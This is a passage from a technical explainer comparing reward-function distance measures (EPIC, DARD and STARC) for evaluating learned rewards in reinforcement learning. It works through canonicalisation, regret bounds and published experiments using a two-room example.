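The capital letters stand for random draws. $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from some distribution over states, and $A$ comes from some distribution over actions. The formula is easier to read with a shorthand. Let $M(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ by a random action and landing in a random state. Then

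$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma M(s') - M(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[M(S)].$$

The middle two terms are potential shaping with $M$ as the potential, and the last term is a constant. The canonical form is therefore a shaped version of the original reward and ranks policies in the same order.

Shaping the reward with a potential $\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. It also changes $M(s)$ by $\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s)$, because $M(s)$ averages the rewards of transitions that all start in $s$. Subtracting the new $M(s)$ cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ in the reward, and adding $\gamma M(s')$ cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$. The last term of the canonical form removes the remaining constants.

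In the two rooms, with both distributions uniform, $M$ is 0 in A and 0.5 in B under the true reward. The canonical reward for staying in B is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.725. Under the shaped reward, staying in B gives 0.5, and $M$ is 2.25 in A and −2.25 in B, with an overall average of 0. The canonical reward is again 0.5 − 2.025 + 2.25 = 0.725.

The constants cancel only if $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that otherwise the term $\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)] - \gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]$ remains. The second step of EPIC removes this term if it is constant. They are more concerned about small samples, where missing transitions distort the averages.

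### The Pearson distance

Canonicalisation deals with shaping but leaves the scale of the reward. EPIC's second step draws transitions from a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$, computes both canonical rewards on each one, and finds their Pearson correlation $\rho$. The distance is

$$D_\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Multiplying either reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves $\rho$ unchanged. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. When the canonical rewards average zero over the coverage distribution, $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them as vectors, with each transition weighted by how often it occurs.

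The Pearson distance is a pseudometric, so it obeys the triangle inequality. This is useful when the true reward takes a lot of work to evaluate, for example because each value requires a human judgement. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting an easier-to-evaluate substitute once and comparing learned rewards with that. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward, every measured distance is off by at most 0.05.

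Here are the raw and EPIC distances from the true reward for several rewards in the two rooms. The raw distance covers only the possible transitions, while EPIC weights all eight combinations of room, action and next room equally.

| Reward | Raw distance | EPIC distance | Same policy ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward times 100 | 99 | 0 | Yes |
| Shaped, $\Phi(B) = 5$ | 6.8 | 0 | Yes |
| Redistributed, 5 and −20 for trying the door | 20.6 | 0.56 | Yes |
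| Extra 0.5 for staying in A | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Habit reward | 1.4 | 0.45 | No |
| True reward times −1 | 2 | 1 | No, reversed |

EPIC ignores scaling and shaping completely, but it places the redistributed reward further from the true reward than it places the habit reward. This order is wrong for someone who will only use the reward in the original building, because only the habit reward changes the ranking there.

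Gleave and colleagues intended this behaviour. They left transition probabilities out of their formula because they wanted a distance that remains meaningful when the environment changes. The redistributed reward becomes harmful if the door gets stuck more often, so a distance meant for any building should be positive. But Skalse and colleagues later proved that EPIC can be positive even for two rewards that rank policies the same way under any dynamics, so it doesn't exactly measure agreement across all buildings either.

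### How much regret a small EPIC distance rules out

Regret is the value an agent loses, by the true reward, when it follows a policy that another reward prefers. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on it for finite environments. Let $\pi_1$ be optimal for the true reward $R_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the learned reward $R_2$. Then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

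where $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the true reward. The number $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two policies do. For every transition and every time step, $K$ times the transition's probability under $\mathcal{D}$ must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at that step. If a policy ever makes a transition that $\mathcal{D}$ leaves out, no $K$ is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

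The 16 is the product 2 × 2 × 4. Suppose two rewards differ by $\delta$ on average over $\mathcal{D}$. Switching from one to the other changes either policy's expected reward by at most $K\delta$ at any step, and so by at most $K\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Choosing a policy by the wrong reward can lower the total reward by twice this, because the wrong reward may make one policy look too good and the other too bad. The second 2 arises because the EPIC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the canonical rewards, after rescaling both to the same size. Undoing the rescaling gives the 4, since canonicalisation can make a reward at most four times as large.

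The bound is very loose. In the two rooms with uniform coverage, $K$ is 8 because the optimal agent eventually repeats a single transition, staying in B, almost all the time. The root mean square of the true reward is 0.5, so the bound is 640 times the distance. No policy can have a regret above 8.78, so the bound is only informative for distances below about 0.014. For the redistributed reward, the bound is 356, but the actual regret is zero. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, uniform coverage can require a $K$ as large as 40,000.

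The bound does establish that regret approaches zero as the distance approaches zero, whatever the dynamics, as long as the coverage is adequate. Gleave and colleagues also prove this for continuous environments, assuming that nearby transitions have similar rewards. A bound in the other direction is impossible for a distance that must work under any dynamics. For instance, if every action leads to a random state, all policies may earn the same amount however different the reward functions are.

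Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that includes all plausible transitions and leaves out impossible ones, which makes $K$ smaller. But the proof assumes that canonical rewards average zero over $\mathcal{D}$. Skalse and colleagues point out that the coverage distribution therefore has to match the one used for canonicalisation. That distribution draws the state, the action and the next state independently, so it inevitably includes impossible transitions. In practice, researchers usually take their coverage from recorded behaviour, so the bound as originally proved doesn't strictly apply to the distances they report.

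### EPIC in a maze

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on rewards written by hand. In one task, a point on a line has to reach the origin, and some of the rewards are shaped versions of others. EPIC gave these equivalent pairs a distance below 0.001. The paper also tested two simpler alternatives. One correlates the total rewards of whole episodes. It gave an equivalent pair a distance of 0.56, because shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$ from each total and the starting position varied between episodes. The other uses gradient descent to search for the closest equivalent reward. It gave an equivalent pair a distance of 0.58 because the search was inaccurate. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training agents on the same rewards would have taken more than four hours.

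EPIC can detect differences between rewards that rollouts miss. In one small grid, two rewards have the same optimal path when the agent's steps always succeed. One of them penalizes falling off a cliff beside the path, so the best route under that reward is a detour if the agent sometimes slips. Training on the grid without slipping would suggest that the rewards are equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

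The main experiment used PointMaze, where a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned rewards in four ways. They fitted one model to labels giving the true reward of each transition, and another to comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The other two models came from adversarial IRL, which alternates between training a policy to imitate an expert and training a reward to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. One of these took only the state as input, and the other took the state and the action.

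They computed each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: a policy acting at random, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. Then they trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall moved, where policies from the original maze run into it. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
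|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Under all three coverage distributions, EPIC clearly separates the two learned rewards that train good agents from the two that don't. It is less useful for fine distinctions. The preference model is about twice as far from the true reward as the regression model, but agents trained on it did better in the test maze than agents trained on either the regression model or the true reward. This suggests that some rewards are easier to learn from, which distances of this kind aren't meant to measure.

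The adversarial models also show why a policy can imitate well even when the reward learned with it is poor. The policies trained alongside those rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. The rewards were apparently reasonable only in the places the imitating policy visited, and a new agent has to pass through many others while it learns.

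The last row of the table shows Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues wrote by hand to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward almost everywhere, but gives a larger reward near a "mirage" state on the far side of the wall than at the real goal. A random policy rarely reaches that state, and an expert has no reason to. Under random coverage, Mirage had a distance of 0.017, less than half that of the best learned model, yet an agent trained on it performed about as badly as one trained on the worst. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.003 to 0.035, was wide relative to the estimate because the result depended on a few chance visits. The problem showed up only under the mixture, which often gets around the wall and then wanders.

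Coverage can also mislead in the opposite direction. When the researchers confined the random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression model's distance rose to 0.71, worse than one adversarial model's 0.56. Mirage's distance was close to zero there too. No black-box test, including rollouts, can detect errors on transitions it never samples, so how reassuring a small EPIC distance is depends on its coverage. Narrow coverage is still often used. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), for example, computes EPIC over transitions from a competent policy, which is where Mirage was hardest to detect.

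### The problem of impossible transitions

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so its averages include rewards for transitions that can't happen. This is usually harmless for a reward written as a formula, but a learned reward is a neural network trained on real transitions, and its output on impossible ones may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, which resembles nothing in the training data.

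In the two-room example, suppose a learned reward is exactly right on every transition that can happen, but gives a million for choosing *stay* in A and ending up in B. That transition is impossible, so the error affects no agent. It still changes the average for room A, which in turn changes the canonical reward of every transition. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards is 0.70, about the same as for an unrelated reward.

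Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces EPIC's random next states with states that the environment could produce:

$$C_\tau(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent might reach from $s$ by a random action, and $S''$ is one it might reach from $s'$. The rest, including the Pearson distance, is the same as in EPIC. DARD needs a model of the transitions, which researchers can take from a simulator or learn from data. It also assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same when someone uses the reward.

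The last term pairs $S'$ with $S''$, a state reached from $s'$, even though the agent may not be able to get from one to the other. This pairing makes the potentials cancel. The second term contributes $\gamma^2\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S'')]$ and the third contributes $-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]$, so the last term must contain both $S'$ and $S''$ to remove them. The cancellation works for any transition model, even a bad one, so errors in the model never make a shaped reward look different from the original.

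DARD still evaluates some impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues argue that these are close to possible ones, which is plausible in a physical simulation with small steps, because $S'$ and $s'$ are near each other. In the two rooms, no impossible transition is close to a possible one. If the agent moves from A to B, $S'$ may be A and $S''$ may be B, and the last term then includes the reward for staying in A and arriving in B. When the coverage consists only of possible transitions, with rooms and actions equally likely, the reward with the impossible million has a DARD distance of 0.93 and an EPIC distance of 0.88.

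DARD also doesn't ignore redistribution, even though it uses the dynamics. With this coverage, both methods give a distance of 0.54 between the redistributed reward and the true one. Wulfe and colleagues prove that DARD is a pseudometric and ignores shaping, but they give no bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD's transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original, so it may not rank policies in the same order.

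### DARD on bouncing balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues therefore rely on experiments in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target. They shaped the true reward and trained a regression model on the shaped version. They trained a second regression model on shuffled transitions, which match the impossible ones that EPIC evaluates, and a third model on preferences. They also wrote a reward that is correct on possible transitions and returns random noise on all others. These are the distances from the true reward under random coverage, with the average return of agents trained on each reward. Higher returns are better here.

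| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
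| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The clearest comparison is between the two regression models in Bouncing Balls. Agents trained on them perform equally well, but EPIC gives one a distance of 0.014 and the other 0.690. The main difference between the models is whether they saw impossible transitions in training, so this is strong evidence that EPIC's large distance comes from those transitions. However, the test was favourable to DARD. The models' inputs included squared distances between successive positions, which the researchers chose because they take extreme values when a ball teleports.

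In Reacher, EPIC wrongly puts the preference model slightly closer to the true reward than the regression model, although agents trained on the preference model earn less than half as much. DARD ranks the two models correctly, but it is hard to tell from its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 that one reward trains a good agent and the other a poor one. In a test of 128 random combinations of Reacher's reward components, small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Most of the exceptions were rewards that gave the agent too little guidance for training to succeed.

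Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model made little difference in most cases. In Bouncing Balls, the regression model's distance rose only from 0.028 to 0.029. The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the regression model's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned transition model overestimated how far the arm would move, so it often predicted positions well outside the target area, where the reward is easy to get right. Wulfe and colleagues warn that such errors can be more serious, since a transition model learned from ordinary driving may never predict a collision. If the coverage contains no collisions either, DARD may treat two rewards as equivalent when they disagree only about crashes.

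DARD's local comparisons cause a different problem when an agent moves only a little at each step. In the original PointMaze, DARD's distance between a regression model and the true reward was 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, while EPIC's distances were 0.015 and 0.034. The reward changes smoothly, so transitions available from the same position have almost the same reward. Subtracting local averages removes most of the true reward and leaves the model's small errors. If the true rewards of neighbouring transitions vary by about 0.001 and the model has independent errors of the same size, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38, even when the model is almost perfect across the maze as a whole. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

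## How is a STARC distance computed?

EPIC and DARD remove potential shaping before they compare rewards, but not S'-redistribution. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both. A forerunner of STARC, *A general framework for reward function distances*, criticised EPIC and DARD as ad hoc and said they handled only some of the transformations that matter. STARC is a family of distances that share the same three components, and each distance is defined for an environment with specific transition probabilities and a specific discount factor.

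### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

The main ingredient is a canonicalisation function $c$, which turns each reward into a standard representative. It must be linear, and $c(R)$ may differ from $R$ only by shaping and redistribution. Two rewards must have the same representative exactly when they differ only by these two changes. The other ingredients are a norm $n$, which measures the size of a representative, and a metric $m$, which measures how far apart two of them are. The distance is

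$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\big(s(R_1),s(R_2)\big),\qquad s(R)=\begin{cases}c(R)/n(c(R)) & \text{if } c(R)\neq 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Without $c$, a shaped reward would look different from the original, and without the division by $n$, a reward would look different from 100 times itself. Canonicalisation also has to come before the division. Over the transitions that can happen, the true two-room reward has a Euclidean length of 1 and its shaped version, with $\Phi(B)=5$, has a length of 6.8. Dividing by these lengths before canonicalising would give two representatives that point in the same direction but differ in size by a factor of 6.8.

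Linearity ensures that multiplying a reward by 100 also multiplies its representative by 100, so the division can cancel the factor. In a later summary of the STARC paper, Joar Skalse writes that the linearity requirement makes the proofs easier and could probably be dropped with some effort.

The metric must be *admissible*, meaning that it stays within constant factors of some norm:

$$\ell\cdot p(x,y)\le m(x,y)\le u\cdot p(x,y)$$

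for a norm $p$ and positive constants $\ell$ and $u$. This excludes, for example, a metric that gives any two different rewards a distance of 1, under which a tiny error would be as bad as a complete reversal. The ordinary Euclidean distance is admissible, and so is the angle between two standardised rewards. For points on a circle of radius 1, the angle in radians is between 1 and 1.57 times the straight-line distance.

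In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call a reward trivial if it ranks all policies equally. Constant rewards are trivial, and so are rewards that consist only of shaping, such as one that gives 4.5 for going from A to B, −5 for going back and −0.5 for remaining in B. The canonical form of a trivial reward is zero everywhere, so it can't be divided by its size, and the definition leaves it unscaled. Two trivial rewards are therefore at distance 0 from each other. If $n$ and $m$ use the same norm, every trivial reward is at distance exactly 1 from every non-trivial reward.

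This makes the distance jump at zero. A reward function that gives 0.001 for staying in B and 0 otherwise is at distance 0 from the true two-room reward. If the 0.001 becomes 0, the distance becomes 1. The jump is reasonable, since the first reward leads an ideal agent to B and the second gives it no reason to go anywhere. But small errors can change the distance a lot when a reward barely distinguishes between policies.

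### Value-Adjusted Levelling

The easiest canonicalisation to compute is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). It starts from any policy $\pi$, which need not be a good one, and sets

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value function of $\pi$ under the reward $R$. The "levelling" replaces the rewards for an action's different outcomes with their average, which removes redistribution. The "value adjustment" is potential shaping, with $V^\pi$ as the potential.

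To see that shaping $R$ leaves the result unchanged, recall that shaping with $\Phi$ lowers the value of every state by $\Phi(s)$ under every policy. The canonical form of the shaped reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma\Phi(S')-\Phi(s)-\big(V^\pi(s)-\Phi(s)\big)+\gamma\big(V^\pi(S')-\Phi(S')\big)\Big].$$

Both pairs of $\Phi$ terms cancel, leaving $c(R)$. Redistribution has no effect either, because it changes neither the average rewards nor the values computed from them. Conversely, if two rewards have the same canonical form, each differs from that form only by shaping and redistribution, so they differ from each other only in those ways. VAL is also linear, because $V^\pi(s)$ is a sum of rewards weighted by how often $\pi$ collects them.

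In effect, VAL replaces the reward for each action with its advantage under $\pi$. The policy has to be the same for every reward in the comparison. Suppose someone used "always move" for the true two-room reward and "always stay" for its shaped version. An agent that always moves earns nothing under the true reward, so its value function is zero and VAL leaves the reward of 1 for staying in B unchanged. In the canonical form of the shaped reward, only moving would have a nonzero reward. The distance between the two rewards would then be 1.41, even though they are equivalent.

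### Distances in the two rooms

If the policy is "always stay", the canonical reward for staying is 0 in both rooms, because the policy already stays. The canonical reward for moving is the return from moving once and then staying, minus the return from always staying. The earlier map of the two rooms used the same baseline, so the true reward's coordinates on that map are its canonical rewards for moving, 7.2 from A and −8.2 from B.

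Under the shaped reward, the average reward is 3.6 for trying to leave A and −4.1 for trying to leave B. Staying forever has a value of 0 in A and 5 in B. The canonical reward for trying to leave is therefore 3.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 7.2 in A and −4.1 − 5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = −8.2 in B, so the distance is 0.

Now add a reward of 0.5 for staying in A to the true reward. Staying in A forever is then worth 5, and the canonical rewards become −5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 3.1 and −10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10) = −4.6. Using the Euclidean or $L_2$ norm, the lengths of (7.2, −8.2) and (3.1, −4.6) are 10.91 and 5.55. Dividing each pair by its length gives (0.660, −0.751) and (0.559, −0.829), and the distance between these points is

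$$\sqrt{0.101^2+0.078^2}\approx0.13.$$

The canonical form assigns the same value to both possible next states, so a full list of its entries would contain every number twice. The division cancels this repetition, and two numbers are enough for the calculation. The same steps give the following distances from the true reward:

| Reward | Canonical rewards for moving from A and B | Angle | Distance |
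|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped, $\Phi(B)=5$ | (7.2, −8.2) | 0° | 0 |
| Redistributed, 5 and −20 for trying the door | (7.2, −8.2) | 0° | 0 |
| Habit reward | (8.2, −8.2) | 3.7° | 0.06 |
| True reward plus 0.5 for staying in A | (3.1, −4.6) | 7.3° | 0.13 |
| 1 for staying in either room | (−1, −1) | 86° | 1.37 |
| 1 for staying in A only | (−8.2, 7.2) | 173° | 2.00 |
| True reward times −1 | (−7.2, 8.2) | 180° | 2 |

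The redistributed reward, which EPIC placed further away than the habit reward, is now at distance 0. A reward for staying in either room gives the agent no reason to prefer B to A, and it is almost at a right angle to the true reward. A reward for staying only in A nearly reverses the true ranking, and its distance of 1.996 is just below the maximum.

These distances hold only for this building. If the doors open half the time, the redistributed reward's distance from the true reward rises from 0 to 1.12. Someone who plans to use a learned reward in a new environment should therefore compute the distance with that environment's transition probabilities.

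### Flattening the classes onto a sphere

A reward for the two rooms consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of room, action and next room, so it is a point in eight-dimensional space. The trivial rewards form a six-dimensional subspace, and adding one of them to a reward never changes the ranking of policies. The rewards that differ from a given reward only by shaping and redistribution form a flat region parallel to this subspace. Canonicalisation maps each such region to a single point. These points form a plane, whose two coordinates are the two numbers in the table above.

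On this plane, rewards that differ only in scale lie on the same ray from the origin. Dividing by the norm moves each point along its ray to the unit circle, and the metric then measures the distance between two points on the circle. The trivial rewards stay at the origin. In a larger environment, the plane becomes a space of $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ dimensions and the circle becomes a sphere. These shapes assume the $L_2$ norm. On the plane, the $L_1$ norm, which adds up absolute values, gives a diamond instead of a circle, and the $L_\infty$ norm, which takes the largest absolute value, gives a square.

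Skalse and colleagues compare this to standardising a utility function over a set of options. Preferences between lotteries determine utilities only up to scale and an added constant, so one can set the utility of one option to zero and scale the vector of remaining utilities to length 1. The standardised utility functions again form a sphere. The comparison is inexact because an agent in an MDP can't produce every possible lottery over trajectories.

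We can collapse each parallel region to a point in many ways, because we can project along the regions onto different planes. VAL with "always stay" projects at a slant. The *minimal* canonicalisation picks the reward with the smallest norm in each class, which for the $L_2$ norm is an orthogonal projection. This is because any reward splits uniquely into a part perpendicular to the trivial rewards and a trivial part, and by Pythagoras' theorem its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths. Every reward in a class has the same perpendicular part, so the shortest is the one whose trivial part is zero.

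For the true two-room reward, the minimal representative gives 0.80 for staying in B, and on average −0.20 for staying in A, −0.18 for trying to leave A and −0.22 for trying to leave B. Its length is 0.89, compared with 15.4 for the VAL representative. The minimal representative assigns zero to impossible transitions, because any other number would make it longer without affecting a policy.

Skalse and Abate describe another canonicalisation, which projects rewards onto the directions in which occupancy measures can vary. This is the same projection as the one that removes the trivial part of a reward, because a reward is trivial exactly when it is perpendicular to every difference between two policies' occupancy measures. The projected reward therefore keeps only what can affect a choice between policies.

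Jenner and colleagues had earlier found a similar representative for shaping alone. In their version of vector calculus, each class of rewards that differ by shaping contains a reward with zero divergence, which they use as the standard form.

The minimal canonicalisation is unique for the $L_2$ norm, including versions that weight transitions differently, but not for $L_\infty$, where many rewards in the same class can have the smallest possible norm. The minimal canonicalisation is convenient in proofs, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it required too much computation.

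### How much the choices matter

All of these choices give distance 0 to the same pairs of rewards, but they can disagree about everything else. Here are distances from the true reward with three canonicalisations, using $L_2$ for both the norm and the metric:

| Reward | VAL, always stay | VAL, always move | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped or redistributed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit reward | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
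| True reward plus 0.5 for staying in A | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1 for staying in either room | 1.37 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 1 for staying in A only | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| True reward times −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that always stays collects the reward for staying at every step, so changes to that reward have a large effect on its value function. The habit reward changes only the reward for moving, and this change is counted once under "always stay". Under "always move" it is counted at every step, and the habit reward is further from the true reward than the reward with the extra 0.5 is. The habit reward is even as far from the true reward as a reward for staying in either room, although of these two only the habit reward has the same optimal policy as the true one. A distance such as 0.13 therefore means little without the canonicalisation, norm and metric used to compute it.

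The choice of norm also affects the distance. With $L_1$ for both the norm and the metric and "always stay" as the policy, the reward for staying in either room is at distance 1.00 instead of 1.37, while the reward with the extra 0.5 remains at 0.13. When both steps use the same norm, the distance can't exceed 2, because two points each at distance 1 from the origin can be at most 2 apart. The limit changes if the steps use different norms.

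Another possible norm is the gap between the best and worst policy values:

$$n(R)=\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi).$$

For the true reward, the gap between the best and worst policies' returns is 8.78. Dividing any nontrivial reward by its own gap makes the best policy earn exactly 1 more than the worst. The gap isn't a norm on the space of all rewards, because it is zero for every trivial reward, even one with large values. It is a norm on canonicalised rewards, where the only trivial reward is zero itself. The triangle inequality holds because the best return under the sum of two rewards is at most the sum of the best returns under each, and the worst return is at least the sum of the worst returns. The drawback is that computing the gap requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward.

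Papers also use different scales. In both of their 2024 papers, Skalse and Abate use the minimal canonicalisation with the $L_2$ norm and halve the final distance, so it runs from 0 to 1. EPIC uses the same range. With the same canonicalisation, the distance for the reward with the extra 0.5 is 0.25 on this scale and 0.50 on the STARC paper's scale.

### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small environment, a computer can find $V^\pi$ by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. A robot or a video game has too many states for this, sometimes infinitely many, so Skalse and colleagues estimate the distance by sampling, using VAL as the canonicalisation.

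The computation uses a fixed policy. A uniformly random one is convenient because it explores on its own. For each reward, a neural network learns to predict the policy's value from each state by repeatedly adjusting each prediction towards the observed reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Then, for each sampled state-action pair, $R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')$ is averaged over sampled next states. This requires being able to sample transitions, but not knowing their probabilities.

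The norm of a vector with $N$ entries is also an average in disguise:

$$L_p(v)=N^{1/p}\;\mathbb{E}_i\big[|v_i|^p\big]^{1/p},$$

where $i$ is a uniformly random entry. The factor $N^{1/p}$ appears in both the normalisation and the final distance, and it cancels. For $L_2$, one can therefore divide each canonical reward by its root mean square over the sampled transitions, and then take the root mean square of the difference. In a continuous environment, sums become integrals, but the estimate is the same. An alternative is to subtract the mean from each canonical reward and compute the Pearson distance, as in EPIC. Subtracting a constant is a form of shaping, so the result is still a valid canonicalisation.

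In their test on Reacher, the simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues sampled states and actions uniformly and used the simulator to compute each next state. This excluded impossible transitions and nearly halved the number of dimensions they had to sample. Reacher is deterministic, so they needed only one next state for each state-action pair.

In a random environment, sampling too few next states can make equivalent rewards look different. Suppose someone knows the values for "always stay" exactly but estimates the canonical form of the redistributed two-room reward from 100 attempts to leave each room. An attempt to leave A contributes either 5 + 9 = 14 or −20, with an average of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 13.6. Typically, the estimated average will be off by about 1.4, and the estimated distance from the true reward will be about 0.1 instead of 0. That is almost as large as the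 distance of 0.13 for the reward with the extra 0.5. Repeating the procedure and averaging the distances wouldn't help, because a distance is never negative, so the errors can't cancel.

If the network's estimate of the value function is off by $e(s)$, the canonical reward changes by $\gamma\mathbb{E}[e(S')]-e(s)$, which is shaping with $e$ as the potential. The estimated canonical reward still ranks policies correctly, but it isn't the right representative of its class, so the computed distance between two equivalent rewards may not be zero.

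Skalse and colleagues suggest that one could compute $V^\pi$ in a separate environment designed to make the calculation easy. This works for shaping, which lowers values by $\Phi$ whatever the dynamics, but it fails for redistribution, which preserves average rewards only under the original dynamics. Suppose someone computes the values of "always move" in a building where the doors open half the time, and uses them to canonicalise rewards for the original building. The distance between the true and redistributed rewards is then 1.11, although they rank all policies the same way in the original building.

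Nyanhongo and colleagues object that finding a value function takes too much computation. It requires repeated updates and can be as much work as finding a good policy, which direct comparisons were meant to avoid. The objection is weaker in small environments, where a researcher can compute a fixed policy's visit counts once and reuse them to evaluate thousands of rewards, since the counts are the same for every reward. It is stronger in large environments, where each reward needs its own trained network and EPIC's plain averages take much less computation. Even there, evaluating a policy is simpler than improving one, since the policy never changes and the researcher can choose one that is easy to evaluate.

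## What does a small STARC distance guarantee?

A small STARC distance guarantees that, in one particular environment, an agent loses little true reward by switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward. Conversely, if the distance is large, some such switch loses a lot of true reward. EPIC provides neither guarantee, and DARD lacks at least the second. How small the distance has to be depends on the environment. In the two rooms, with the "always stay" version, the guarantee becomes useful once the distance falls to about 0.01.

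### Soundness and completeness

Let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the learned one. Skalse and colleagues call a distance $d$ *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all rewards and all policies with $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\cdot\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left side is the regret from replacing $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$. The bracket is the range of the true reward, meaning the gap between the best and worst policies. In the two rooms, this range is 8.78. Dividing the regret by the range gives the relative size of the loss, since a loss of 5 is serious when the range is 8.78 but trivial when it is 1,000.

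A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, at least one switch from a policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that the learned reward ranks no lower satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\ge\;L\cdot\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

Completeness also requires any two trivial rewards to be at distance 0.

The worst-case regret, $W$, is the largest share of the range that such a switch can lose. For a non-trivial true reward, soundness and completeness together mean that $L\,d\le W\le U\,d$. Up to the constants $U$ and $L$, soundness ensures that a small distance implies a small worst-case regret, and completeness ensures that a large distance implies a large one. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has both properties.

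### Why a small distance limits the loss

If two rewards differ by at most $\delta$ on every transition, the values of any policy under them differ by at most $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Call this limit $e$. Whenever the learned reward ranks the new policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as the old policy $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)\le J_2(\pi_1)+e\le J_2(\pi_2)+e\le J_1(\pi_2)+2e,$$

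so the switch loses at most $2e$. The learned reward can make the old policy look worse than it is and the new one look better, and each error is at most $e$.

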